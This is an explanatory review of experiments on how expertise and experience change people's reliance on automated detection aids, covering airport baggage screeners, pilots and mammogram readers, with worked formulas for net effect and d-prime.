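# How expertise and experience change analysts' reliance on automated detections

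## Machine cues, their errors and the meanings of expertise

Target-detection software searches images for objects such as vehicles in aerial photographs, knives in X-rayed luggage or tumours in mammograms, and marks where they may be. A person usually looks at the marked image and makes the decision. Since the early 1990s, researchers have run experiments on how such automated advice changes people's decisions. Some compare novices with experts, and others compare people who have seen a machine fail with people who have not. Few have used serving imagery analysts. Most of the evidence comes from airport screeners, radiologists, military cadets, security professionals, pilots and students in simulated control rooms, and how well it applies to analysts depends on how similar the tasks are.

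### Boxes, silence and errors

An analyst searching an aerial photograph of a farm for military vehicles might see a box that software has drawn around a dark rectangle beside a barn. The box is an automated cue, which is a mark, box, alarm or label that signals to a person whether a target is present. The rectangle may be a truck or a water trough, and the analyst may accept or reject the box, so there are four possible outcomes.

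| | Analyst accepts the box | Analyst rejects the box |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a truck | Correct detection | Missed truck, although the software had found it |
| The object is a trough | False report | Correct rejection |

Accepting the box is called compliance, which means acting as if a target is present because the machine has marked one. Compliance is neither good nor bad in itself, but following wrong machine advice, such as an incorrect box, is a commission error.

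Analysts also draw information from unmarked areas. If the software marks nothing in the northern half of the photograph, the analyst may skim or skip that half. Treating all or part of an image as clear because the machine marked nothing is reliance on silence. Some papers call this "reliance", a word that others use for any dependence on a machine. Reliance on silence saves time when the ground is empty. If a truck is there and the analyst misses it because the machine did not flag it, the analyst has made an omission error.

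Compliance and reliance need separate names because a person can change one and keep the other. An analyst who has checked many false detections has reason to distrust the aid's boxes, but not yet to distrust the absence of a box. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, a study of a simulated drone collision-avoidance task, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note that in earlier work an aid's false alarms and misses had asymmetrical effects on compliance and reliance. They consider the cause unclear, suggesting that one kind of error may be easier to notice or that the difference may lie in how much people trust the aid.

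A miscue can cause both a false alarm and a miss in the same image. For example, the software may box a trough while a truck stands under trees at the edge of the field, and the analyst may report the trough as a vehicle, miss the truck, or do both. If a study records only the answer "vehicle present", it will score a report of the trough as correct. Asking people to point at what they found would reveal the error.

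Automation bias is the tendency to make commission and omission errors by relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The definition goes back to research on airliner cockpits. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A related fault, complacency, is checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is correct, or better than one's own judgment.

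*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias, which can lead to the same wrong answer. In the weak form, a person follows a machine's cue, or the absence of one, without consulting contrary evidence that was within easy reach. In the strong form, the person is aware of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The distinction matters for expertise because skill at reading photographs does not help an analyst who accepts the box without looking inside it, and is of limited help to one who looks, sees a trough, and decides that the software must be right.

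Two measures of accuracy recur in the experiments. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that a reader or a machine detects. It is easy to inflate, since an analyst who reports a vehicle in every photograph has a sensitivity of 100%. The other measure, d-prime or d′, expresses how well someone tells targets from non-targets, separately from how readily they say "target". Its ingredients are the hit rate H, the share of target images that the person calls targets, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of empty images that the person calls targets:

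d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. An analyst with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has a d′ of about 2. So does a colleague with H = 0.93 and F = 0.31, who finds more trucks only by also reporting more troughs as trucks. An aid can therefore raise sensitivity (H) without improving anyone's judgment, by making people readier to say "target".

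### What studies mean by experience

Researchers use the word "experience" for at least four things, and two studies that seem to disagree about it may have measured different ones.

Task skill is measured accuracy at the task without the machine. Measuring it takes time because researchers have to test people unaided. Seniority is years in the job, rank or certification. It is easy to record but may not reflect task skill. Someone who has read photographs for twenty years but seldom learned which vehicles he missed has had little chance to improve, and a promotion can take a skilled photo reader away from images altogether.

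Familiarity with AI is general knowledge and use of such systems, and its effects do not seem to be linear. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief on high-stakes uses of AI, including military ones, cites behavioural research in which people who know nothing about a technology tend to fear and reject it, while people with a little familiarity can become overconfident in it. It also cites a study in which drivers who first encountered a capable automated system carried their trust over to other, potentially less capable systems. Even knowing a great deal may not help much. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, was probably better placed than almost any other driver to learn the limits of the company's Autopilot. He tested it in 2016 and wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails or calls.

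Failure experience is narrower and means having seen this machine, or one of its functions, go wrong. People with failure experience may know when to check, which is why some trainers stage failures, but they may also overreact. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion in which people who had seen an algorithm err then discounted it even where it demonstrably outperformed human judgment.

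An analyst may have some of the four kinds of expertise and lack others. A veteran who is highly skilled at the task may never have used detection software, while a recruit who has used it for a month may have seen it draw boxes around forty troughs.

Each of them is a possible moderator, a characteristic of the person or the task that changes the size or direction of the machine's effect. Moderators are easy to overlook because most trials report an average first. Suppose an aid raises accuracy by ten percentage points for half a team and lowers it by ten for the other half. The team's average stays the same, so a manager who reads only the average will conclude that the aid does nothing, even though giving it only to the first half would raise their accuracy by ten points.

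### The net effect of an aid

A short formula shows how one aid can help one person and harm another:

net effect = r × G − (1 − r) × L

The share of cues that are correct is r. G is the gain in accuracy when the cue is correct, and L is the loss when it is wrong, both relative to what the same person would have achieved unaided. The absence of an alert also counts as a cue here, and it is correct only when there is nothing to find. The figures in the following table are invented.

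| Reader and images | r | Unaided | With right cues | With wrong cues | Overall with the aid | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, ordinary images | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Expert, ordinary images | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | +0.01 |
| Expert, hard images | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.505 | −0.095 |

The novice gains 0.25 from a right cue and loses 0.25 to a wrong one. Since four cues in five are right, the net effect is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. The expert gains only 0.05 from a right cue, having found most of those targets already, and loses 0.15 to a wrong one, so the net effect is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01. On hard images, the expert gains 0.15 from a right cue and loses 0.20 to a wrong one, but the software is right only three times in ten, so the net effect is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.095.

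How good would the aid have to be on hard images before the expert broke even? Setting the net effect to zero gives r × G = (1 − r) × L, and solving for r gives

break-even r = L ÷ (G + L)

For the hard images this is 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57. The same calculation for ordinary images gives 0.50 for the novice and 0.75 for the expert. So the expert needs a better machine to benefit, although each wrong cue harms the expert less than the novice. If r were 0.6 on ordinary images, the novice would gain 0.05 and the expert would lose 0.03, and the average effect in a trial with equal numbers of each would be a gain of 0.01. The mix of images also matters, because with the expert's figures in the table, the small gain on ordinary images disappears once about one image in ten is hard.

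The formula treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a missile launcher is worse than misreporting a trough. Machines also tend to fail on particular kinds of image, so a researcher has to measure L on the images where the machine is wrong and G on those where it is right, comparing each with unaided performance on the same images. G and L may also change with r, because people may check more often once they notice that an aid errs a lot.

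*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an early experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid gave correct prompts for 88, no prompt for six and a wrong directive for six. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments could not.

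Students handled an average of 88.67 events correctly with the aid and 83.68 without it. On the 88 events with correct prompts, the averages were 83.03 and 71.85. By subtraction, on the twelve events where the aid failed, aided students got 5.64 right and unaided students 11.83. In the formula, G is therefore about 0.13 and L about 0.52, and with r at 0.88 the net effect is a gain of five percentage points. The break-even value of r is about 0.80. With the same gains and losses, an aid that was right on three events in four would have made these students less accurate than they were with no aid.

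The two kinds of failure did different amounts of damage. When the aid stayed silent, aided students missed 41% of the events, as against 3% for unaided students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), which reported the published version of the experiment. When the aid gave a wrong directive, they followed it about 65% of the time. (The discussion in Skitka's report puts aided students' accuracy on the silent events at 65%, but the report's own mean of 2.44 misses in six implies 59%.)

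### Three expectations about experts

None of those students was an expert, and researchers have had quite different expectations of what expertise would change.

Intuitively, expertise should protect analysts from a detector's errors. Analysts who can interpret the image can check whether a detection is right, while novices who cannot recognize a truck have no basis for disagreeing with the software. On this checking view, L should shrink as task skill grows. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 mammogram experiment that partly supports this view. Wrong AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, but the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Kahn and colleagues use similar reasoning to recommend qualification standards for users, although they have in mind knowledge of the system and its limits more than knowledge of the task. They do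 not consider this knowledge sufficient, and write that even the most experienced users can over-rely on a system with a poor interface.

On the rival attention view, the fault lies in where people look, and skill cannot correct what a person never examines. The main statement of this view is Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. When an aid is reliable, it is sensible most of the time to attend to other tasks, and this applies to experts under load as much as to beginners. They report complacency in both naive and expert participants and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. They also report automation bias in both groups, in individuals and in teams,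 and conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

Finding an effect in both novices and experts shows that experts are not immune, but it does not show that the two groups are equally affected. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves include personal characteristics among the causes in their model. The statement about training is also too strong if it means that training does nothing. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, those explicitly taught about omission and commission errors followed 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instructions. The teaching made no difference to omission errors. Adding a second crew member or an on-screen prompt to verify did not reduce either kind of error.

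Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single-task settings too, including the detection of cancers in radiological images. This suggests that competition between tasks cannot fully explain the bias, and that it may also affect analysts who have only one photograph to examine.

The most striking support for the attention view comes from professional pilots. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the dials, flew simulated flights that contained opportunities for both kinds of error. Varying how accountable the researchers held pilots for their performance had no significant effect. A later analysis of the data found that pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. Most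 readers encounter the finding about experience second-hand. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a page of the study, report that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. They give no figure for the difference, and the study's abstract does not mention it, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

Other results from the same research programme suggest how experience might do harm. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots had been reminded during preparation that five other indicators of fire were available, yet almost all of them shut down an engine. They did not lack the knowledge, since they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Many also misremembered the event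 and justified the shutdown by citing confirming indicators that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, took these phantom memories as a sign that experience "can work against a pilot", because it leads pilots to see what they expect to see.

The pilot finding may not carry over to photographs. Mosier distinguishes two kinds of judgment. In one, a person interprets uncertain signs in the physical world, as when an experienced pilot looks out of the window and recognises that it is time to descend. In the other, a person checks that electronic readings agree with one another. This takes step-by-step analysis, and an experienced person's sense of what looks right can mislead. Searching a photograph is much closer to the first kind. Any qualified pilot can read a fire indicator, so seniority adds little to the ability to check one, but checking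 a box marked on a photograph requires the skill that separates experts from novices. The pilot study also compared only professionals. Those with longer careers may have spent more years with automation that hardly ever failed, so they would have been very familiar with it but had little experience of its failures.

A third group of researchers would consider how much an expert can gain or lose from an aid before considering the psychology. An expert who is right on 85% of images can gain at most 15 points from any aid, and can lose far more. Most correct cues point at things the expert had already found. The cues that might add something new fall on the hard images, and if those are also hard for software, the cues are least reliable there. On this little-to-gain view, an expert can check more carefully than a novice, lose less to each wrong cue, and still end up worse off. In the invented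 example, the expert needed an aid that was right 75% of the time, while the novice needed one that was right 50% of the time. Researchers who hold this view usually have in mind a mammography study in which skilled readers missed more hard cancers with computer prompts.

The weak point of the little-to-gain view is its assumption that machines and experts find the same images hard. When they find different images hard, the expert has a lot to gain. If the software in the example had been right on 80% of the hard images instead of 30%, the expert would have gained eight points on them. The view therefore depends on the software's accuracy on the images that good readers find hard, which can't be determined from a vendor's overall accuracy figure.

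The checking view and the attention view differ only in their predictions about L. Under the checking view, L should fall as task skill rises, whereas under the attention view it should be about the same for everyone who is equally busy. To distinguish between them, an experimenter has to show both novices and experts right and wrong cues, and also measure each group's performance on the same images without the aid.

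## Airport security screeners compared with students

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns and knives. Half of each group had an automated aid. The paper does not report a separate score for the images on which the aid was wrong.

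The screeners had passed the training and certification that European rules require, but they averaged only about 16 months of experience, and none had more than 36. They were experts because of their skill at the task more than their seniority. In an unaided test beforehand, which showed each image for four seconds, their average d′ was 2.60, compared with 1.63 for the students. Some of the screeners were probably still improving. European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, or 36 hours over three years, on top of initial training. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved quickly over roughly the first 50 hours.

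In the main test, each person judged 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. They had up to 20 seconds for each image and had to click on the suspect object before rejecting a bag. Participants with the aid could switch at any time between no help, a red frame around the whole bag and one around the suspect object. The aid was right on 75% of images and never missed a target. Its errors were miscues and false alarms on harmless bags. The experimenters told participants only that it might sometimes fail.

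| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Weapons correctly marked | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |

The aid raised the students' d′ by 0.34, an effect size of 1.13, so the gain was slightly larger than the typical spread between individuals. The screeners' d′ rose by only 0.04, an effect size of 0.14, which could easily have been due to chance. Students with the aid still remained far behind screeners without it.

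Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that novices benefited more than experts from the aid. The marking scores support this better than d′ does. Students' marking scores rose by 15 percentage points and screeners' by four, and the interaction between expertise and the aid was significant (p = 0.009). For d′, only one group showed a clear gain, but that does not establish that the two groups' gains differ, and the interaction was only a trend (p = 0.060, where the usual threshold is 0.05). Each of the four groups had only 15 people, after the exclusion of one student who did very poorly.

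The aid also changed the screeners' behaviour, although their d′ stayed flat. Calculating from the group averages for d′ and response bias, screeners without the aid reported a weapon in about 76% of the bags that contained one and 6% of the bags that did not. With the aid, the figures were about 84% and 9%. Aided screeners found more weapons because they were readier to say "weapon", and they were no better at telling the two kinds of bag apart. The paper's discussion describes this shift the other way round, but its table of results shows that both groups reported more targets with the aid. Some of the extra correct reports did not come from spotting the weapon. Aided screeners rejected 84% of the bags with weapons but clicked on the weapon in only 78%, a gap of six points, compared with two points without the aid. For students the gap grew from about six points to about ten. One would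 expect this if people sometimes clicked on the harmless object in a miscue.

### Measuring deference by agreement

Screeners followed the aid more than students did, the opposite of what Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected. When the aid signalled a weapon, screeners rejected the bag 76% of the time and students 58%. When it signalled no weapon, screeners cleared the bag 96% of the time and students 88%. By the usual measures, then, screeners showed more compliance with the aid's alarms and more reliance on its all-clears, although the two groups gave it similar ratings for trust.

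Chavaillaz and colleagues' explanation is that experts are better judges of how reliable an aid is. On their account, screeners make up their own minds and use the aid to confirm the decision, while students use it to guide the decision. They point out that the screeners' compliance of 76% almost equals the aid's reliability of 75%.

A simpler explanation is that both measures count how often the person and the machine give the same answer, and two good detectors will often agree even when they work independently. This aid never missed a weapon, so every bag it passed was harmless. A perfect screener who ignored the aid would have cleared all of those bags and scored 100% on reliance on silence.

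The same screener would also have scored high on compliance. Take 200 bags, of which 100 contain weapons, and suppose that the aid's 50 failures were half miscues and half false alarms. It would have signalled a weapon in all 100 of the bags with weapons and in 25 others. A perfect screener rejects 100 of those 125 bags, which gives a compliance of 80%. (This also undoes the match between 76% and 75%. The 75% is the share of all images on which the aid was right. Of its alarms, 80% were on bags with a weapon and only 60% pointed at the weapon itself.)

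The unaided groups make it possible to estimate what real people would have scored by ignoring the aid.

| | Compliance | Reliance on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners, measured | 76% | 96% |
| Screeners, if they had ignored the aid | 62% | 94% |
| Students, measured | 58% | 88% |
| Students, if they had ignored the aid | 41% | 89% |
| Perfect screener who ignored the aid | 80% | 100% |

Skill alone accounts for most of the difference in reliance on the aid's silence. It also accounts for the difference in compliance, because screeners exceeded their estimate by 14 points and students exceeded theirs by 17. The estimates are rough because they assume that group averages can stand in for individuals. The measured figures also exclude three of the 15 screeners, who kept the aid switched off throughout. The excess isn't all deference, since a correct frame can also help people see a knife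 they would have overlooked. Still, these figures are not evidence that screeners deferred to the aid more than students did.

Experts may use the aid to confirm their own judgments, while novices follow it. Students who trusted the aid more also complied with it more (a correlation of 0.56), whereas screeners showed no such relation. That fits the idea, but it comes from only 15 students and 12 screeners. The shift in response bias fits less well. The aid made screeners more willing to report a weapon by nearly as much as it did students, though people who had already made up their minds should have shifted less. Chavaillaz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask participants how they used the aid. An experimenter could find out by recording each person's answer before and after the cue appears.

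They also concede that guns and knives are fairly easy for screeners to detect, and that screeners might have used the aid as a guide if they had been looking for explosives.

### Hard targets for professionals

These experiments use both assembled bombs and bare explosives. An assembled bomb has a power source, a trigger and a detonator, usually joined by wires, and screeners can learn to recognise these parts. A bare explosive has none of these parts and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

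Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners at two international airports with and without software that detects explosives. The experienced screeners were already good at finding assembled bombs, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives. For screeners with less than a year in the job, it substantially improved detection of both. The two groups differed in their familiarity with automated aids as well as in their time on the job, so either difference could have contributed.

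A later experiment tested the same screeners on both easy and hard targets, so it didn't need to compare groups of people. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 screeners one of three simulated explosives detectors. Huegli gives the figures in *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich research centre for airport security.

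| Detector | Explosives it flagged | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Screeners' compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use at airports | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the assembled bombs whichever detector they had, including the one that flagged only 21%. They were confident about these bombs and needed little help. They were less confident about bare explosives and performed worse unaided, and the two better detectors helped them a great deal. The benefit depended on how well a person could find that kind of target without the machine, since the same screener can be an expert on assembled bombs and close to a novice on bare explosives.

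Automated aids do not always help novices. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 people with no screening experience look for guns and knives, with an aid for half the trials. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with the mouse, and the aid indicated only whether the bag contained a threat, not where it was. Participants performed worse with the aid, although it was right 85% of the time. The weapons were at easy viewing angles, and Rieger and colleagues conclude that the aid did not help because it was no better than the participants were on their own.

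Compliance in the 2020 experiment followed the share of alarms that were true (last two columns of the table). Huegli describes this as a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms begin to ignore true ones. But agreement is a poor measure here too. A screener who ignored the detector and recognised every explosive would reject only the flagged bags that contained one, which is 30% or 50% of them. Compliance would then match the share of true alarms even if the screener had learned nothing about the detector.

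Screeners' responses to true alarms are better evidence. With the detector that had a 20% false-alarm rate, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so screener and detector together found fewer of these explosives than the detector flagged alone. Screeners may have distrusted the detector, or they may have looked inside the frame and failed to recognize the explosive because it resembled cheese or soap. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random.

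If false alarms do cause distrust, the effect may well be stronger at airports. Only about 1–2% of the bags a screener sees contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for testing. At that rate, a detector that flags 86% of explosives and 20% of other bags is right in only about 4–8% of its alarms, compared with 30% in the experiment.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked how much people add to an automated aid. Eighteen graduate students in Beijing worked with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the aid gave only a "danger" or "safe" signal, the students' d′ was about 70% higher than the aid's at 70% reliability, 41% higher at 80% and 11% higher at 90%. When the most reliable aid also expressed degrees of confidence, the students did worse than it would have done alone (d′ of 1.87 against 2.56). There were only six students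 at each level, and none worked without the aid, so the experiment cannot show how much the aid helped them. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, although such people have the most to gain from following it.

### When the same search gets harder

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) varied the difficulty of the search while keeping the automated detector's accuracy the same. The study tested 100 professional screeners on bombs, guns and knives hidden in laptops and other electrical goods, such as kettles. One group saw the electrical goods in separate trays, and another saw them inside packed bags. Both groups had a detector that drew a frame around 12 of the 16 bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the images without a target. A third group saw the trays without a detector.

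The detector helped screeners find more bombs in trays, but detection in packed bags fell again. The paper gives separate figures for right and wrong advice, which are more informative than the overall rates from the experiment with students. The separate figures are arranged here by how often screeners reported a target.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, with frame | 58% | 46% |
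| Bomb, no frame | 40% | 18% |
| No target, with frame | 13% | 8% |
| No target, no frame | 9% | 3% |

Screeners ignored 42% of the true alarms in trays and 54% in bags. When the detector missed a bomb, screeners also missed it 60% of the time in trays and 82% in bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that greater difficulty made screeners comply less with alarms and rely too much on the absence of an alarm.

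The figures don't fully support the conclusion about what happened when the detector marked nothing. Bombs are harder to see in packed bags, and no group searched packed bags without the detector. Some of the 82% would have been missed by any screener, and a screener who never looked at the frames would have received the same score for "over-reliance".

The conclusion about alarms may even be backwards, because frames appeared to matter more when the search was harder. Screeners reported framed bombs more often than unframed ones by 18 percentage points in trays and 28 in packed bags, although they reported fewer framed bombs in total when the search was harder. The comparison is rough because the framed and unframed bombs were different. On harmless images, a frame raised the rate of wrong reports by only four or five points, so these professionals rarely accepted a frame just because it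 was there.

Together, screeners and detector found roughly half of the bombs in trays and two in five of those in bags, while the detector alone framed three in four. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, regardless of the screener's judgment, and having screeners continue to inspect all the images. *Beyond the Checkpoint*, from Canada's airport screening authority (CATSA), describes preliminary tests of a different arrangement, in which officers see only the images that trigger an alarm for a potential explosive or other prohibited item. Officers then look at far fewer harmless bags, but they depend entirely on the detector to flag threats. Under this arrangement, the screeners in the 2022 experiment would not have seen any of the unframed bombs, of which they found 40% in trays and 18% in bags.

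### Miscues and missed knives

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested how a wrong frame affects the search of the rest of the bag. They recruited 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The software searched only for explosives, while the screeners had to find bombs, guns and knives. Each screener judged 534 colour images containing 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives.

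All the screeners received correct alarms on 48 of the bombs and 32 wrong alarms on other bags. For one group, all the wrong alarms were on bags without any prohibited item. For another, all were miscues, on bags that contained a gun or a knife. A third group received half of each kind. The experimenters told all the screeners in advance that a frame might be a miscue and gave them 66 practice images with feedback.

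The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher in the two groups that received miscues. Detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, fell less, and screeners in every group found at least 90% of the bombs.

The eight-point loss understates the harm of a single miscue, because the detection rate covers all 32 bags with knives and only 16 of them had a miscue in the group whose wrong alarms were all miscues. If the whole loss fell on those 16 bags, their detection rate dropped by about 16 points. In the group that received only false alarms, no bag with a knife had a frame, so that group comes close to an unaided baseline, and the loss L in the net-effect formula would be about 0.16 for knives. The screeners who received a mixture of errors had miscues on only eight of the bags with knives, yet did no better than the miscue-only group. Huegli and colleagues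 suggest that the miscue-only group had learned that a wrong frame meant there was a weapon somewhere else, while a wrong frame was much less informative for the mixed group.

The study also used a stricter measure of compliance than the 2019 experiment, counting only clicks on the framed object. By this measure, screeners accepted far fewer wrong frames than right ones, and the group that received only miscues accepted the fewest. They recognised most miscues, yet they missed more knives. This fits poorly with the checking view, which holds that an expert who can tell that a cue is wrong should be largely safe from it. A screener can dismiss a frame around a harmless bottle and still miss the knife in the opposite corner.

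It is less certain why they missed the knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead people to stop searching too soon, but the groups did not differ in how long they took over bags with guns or knives. The researchers propose recording where screeners look, which would help explain the misses. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes a related experiment that uses eye-tracking to measure how long screeners look at threats with and without newer software that marks guns and knives as well as explosives. The data analysis was not yet complete in June 2025. The question has become more pressing since then because the European Civil Aviation Conference's list of evaluated equipment (ECAC, 2026) now includes software of this kind.

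For now, the 2025 paper recommends a second search for every bag with an alarm, and CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) recommends clear instructions to inspect the whole image whenever the explosives detector goes off.

The miscue experiment included no novices. Huegli and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which students looked for knives in bags and missed most of them when the aid framed something else. The professionals' performance fell much less, but expertise may not explain the difference. The students had greyscale images, which are harder to search. Their aid was also designed to detect knives, so a frame in the wrong place gave them a reason to think that they had found the knife. The screeners' aid detected explosives, so its frames gave them no reason to stop looking for a knife. Huegli and colleagues note that how experienced and inexperienced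 screeners compare in their reactions to different kinds of error still needs to be studied.

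## Skilled mammogram readers who missed more hard cancers with computer prompts

In a British trial, 50 professional readers of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) judged the same images with and without computer prompts, so researchers could measure each reader's skill and see who gained from the prompts. The airport experiments on miscues did not allow this comparison. A later reanalysis found that the prompts slightly helped most readers with easy cancers, but the six most skilled readers missed more of the hard cancers when they had prompts. The view that experts have little to gain from automated detections depends heavily on this result, which is less certain than it appears.

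### A trial with no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, give the official account of the trial, which they first published in 2004. They ran it at five English screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each judged films from 180 women twice, with and without prompts, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had caught 40 of these cancers and missed 20 that experts could see signs of when they went back to the films.

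The prompts came from R2 ImageChecker, a 1990s program that marked suspicious areas on a printout of the digitised films. Readers were supposed to study the films first, then look at the printout before deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the trial's three sets of films, the program left only 23% to 41% of the healthy women's images unmarked, so readers had many false marks to dismiss.

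On average, the prompts had almost no effect. Readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without them and 24.2% with them, and recalled about 18% of the healthy women either way. The original team found no difference in the prompts' effect between more and less able readers. For a second experiment, they chose 44 cancers that a reader had once missed, favoring those the program marked, which made the test easier for the program. Sensitivity rose from 78% without prompts to 81% with them, just short of statistical significance.

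An average effect of zero could mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that gains and losses cancelled out. To find out which, a group led from City University London used the trial's raw data to compare each reader's decisions with and without prompts on the same cancer (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005, *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*). When the program had marked the cancer, the decision with prompts was better 147 times and worse 113 times. When it had marked nothing, or only the wrong place, the decision with prompts was better 73 times and worse 89 times.

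Many of these changes would have happened without prompts, because readers often change their minds about a doubtful film on a second look. But the changes tended to improve decisions when the program was right and worsen them when it was wrong (p = 0.027). The test treats all the decisions as independent, although the same readers and cancers recur, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

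These figures can be put into the net-effect formula. The program was right about 75% of the cancers, so r is 0.75. Correct prompts cut the miss rate from 14.0% to 12.4%, so G is about 0.016. Wrong prompts raised it from 57.1% to 59.4%, so L is about 0.023. The net effect is a gain of roughly half a percentage point, and the break-even value of r is about 0.59. Neither G nor L is reliably different from zero, but both are averages over all 50 readers.

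### Sorting readers by skill and cancers by difficulty

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues asked whether the effect of the prompts depended on the reader and on how hard the cancer was to see.

Each cancer first received a difficulty score, d, equal to the share of readers who missed it without prompts. Eighteen of the 60 cancers scored zero because every reader had recalled them. The average score was 0.24.

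Each reader received a skill score, s, also based on the readings without prompts:

s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall, so s is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A reader who recalls 48 of the 60 women with cancer and 24 of the 120 healthy women has a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.80 and an s of 0.60. A reader who recalls every woman scores zero. Like d′, s therefore does not rise just because a reader is readier to say "cancer". The 50 readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57.

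The next step was to fit two logistic models, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other quantities. The outcome here was whether a reader recalled a woman with cancer. One model used the readings without prompts and the other the readings with them, and each estimated the probability from d and s. The models could include curves and combinations of the two scores, but a stepwise procedure kept a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for complexity. The difference between the models is the estimated impact of the prompts:

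impact(d, s) = p with prompts(d, s) − p without prompts(d, s)

For a reader with an s of 0.51 and a cancer with a d of 0.28, the estimated chance of a recall rises from 66% to 75% with prompts, an impact of about +0.09. For a reader with an s of 0.76 and a cancer that half the readers missed, it falls from 74% to 51%, an impact of about −0.22. Only one reader was that skilled, so the second estimate depends a good deal on the shape of the fitted curve.

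Povyakalo and colleagues then drew a contour map of the impact for every combination of skill and difficulty. The map had a region of gain and a region of loss, and they used it to choose cutoffs. They classed the six readers with an s of at least 0.65 as "highly discriminating" and the 15 cancers with a d of at least 0.5 as difficult. Finally, they checked the readers' actual decisions to see whether the groups differed as the map suggested.

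| | 45 easier cancers | 15 hard cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, no prompts | 90% found | 29% found |
| 6 most skilled readers, no prompts | 92% found | 40% found |
| Program alone | 82% marked | 27% marked |
| Change with prompts, 44 less skilled readers | +1.6 points | not reported |
| Change with prompts, 6 most skilled readers | not reported | −14.5 points |

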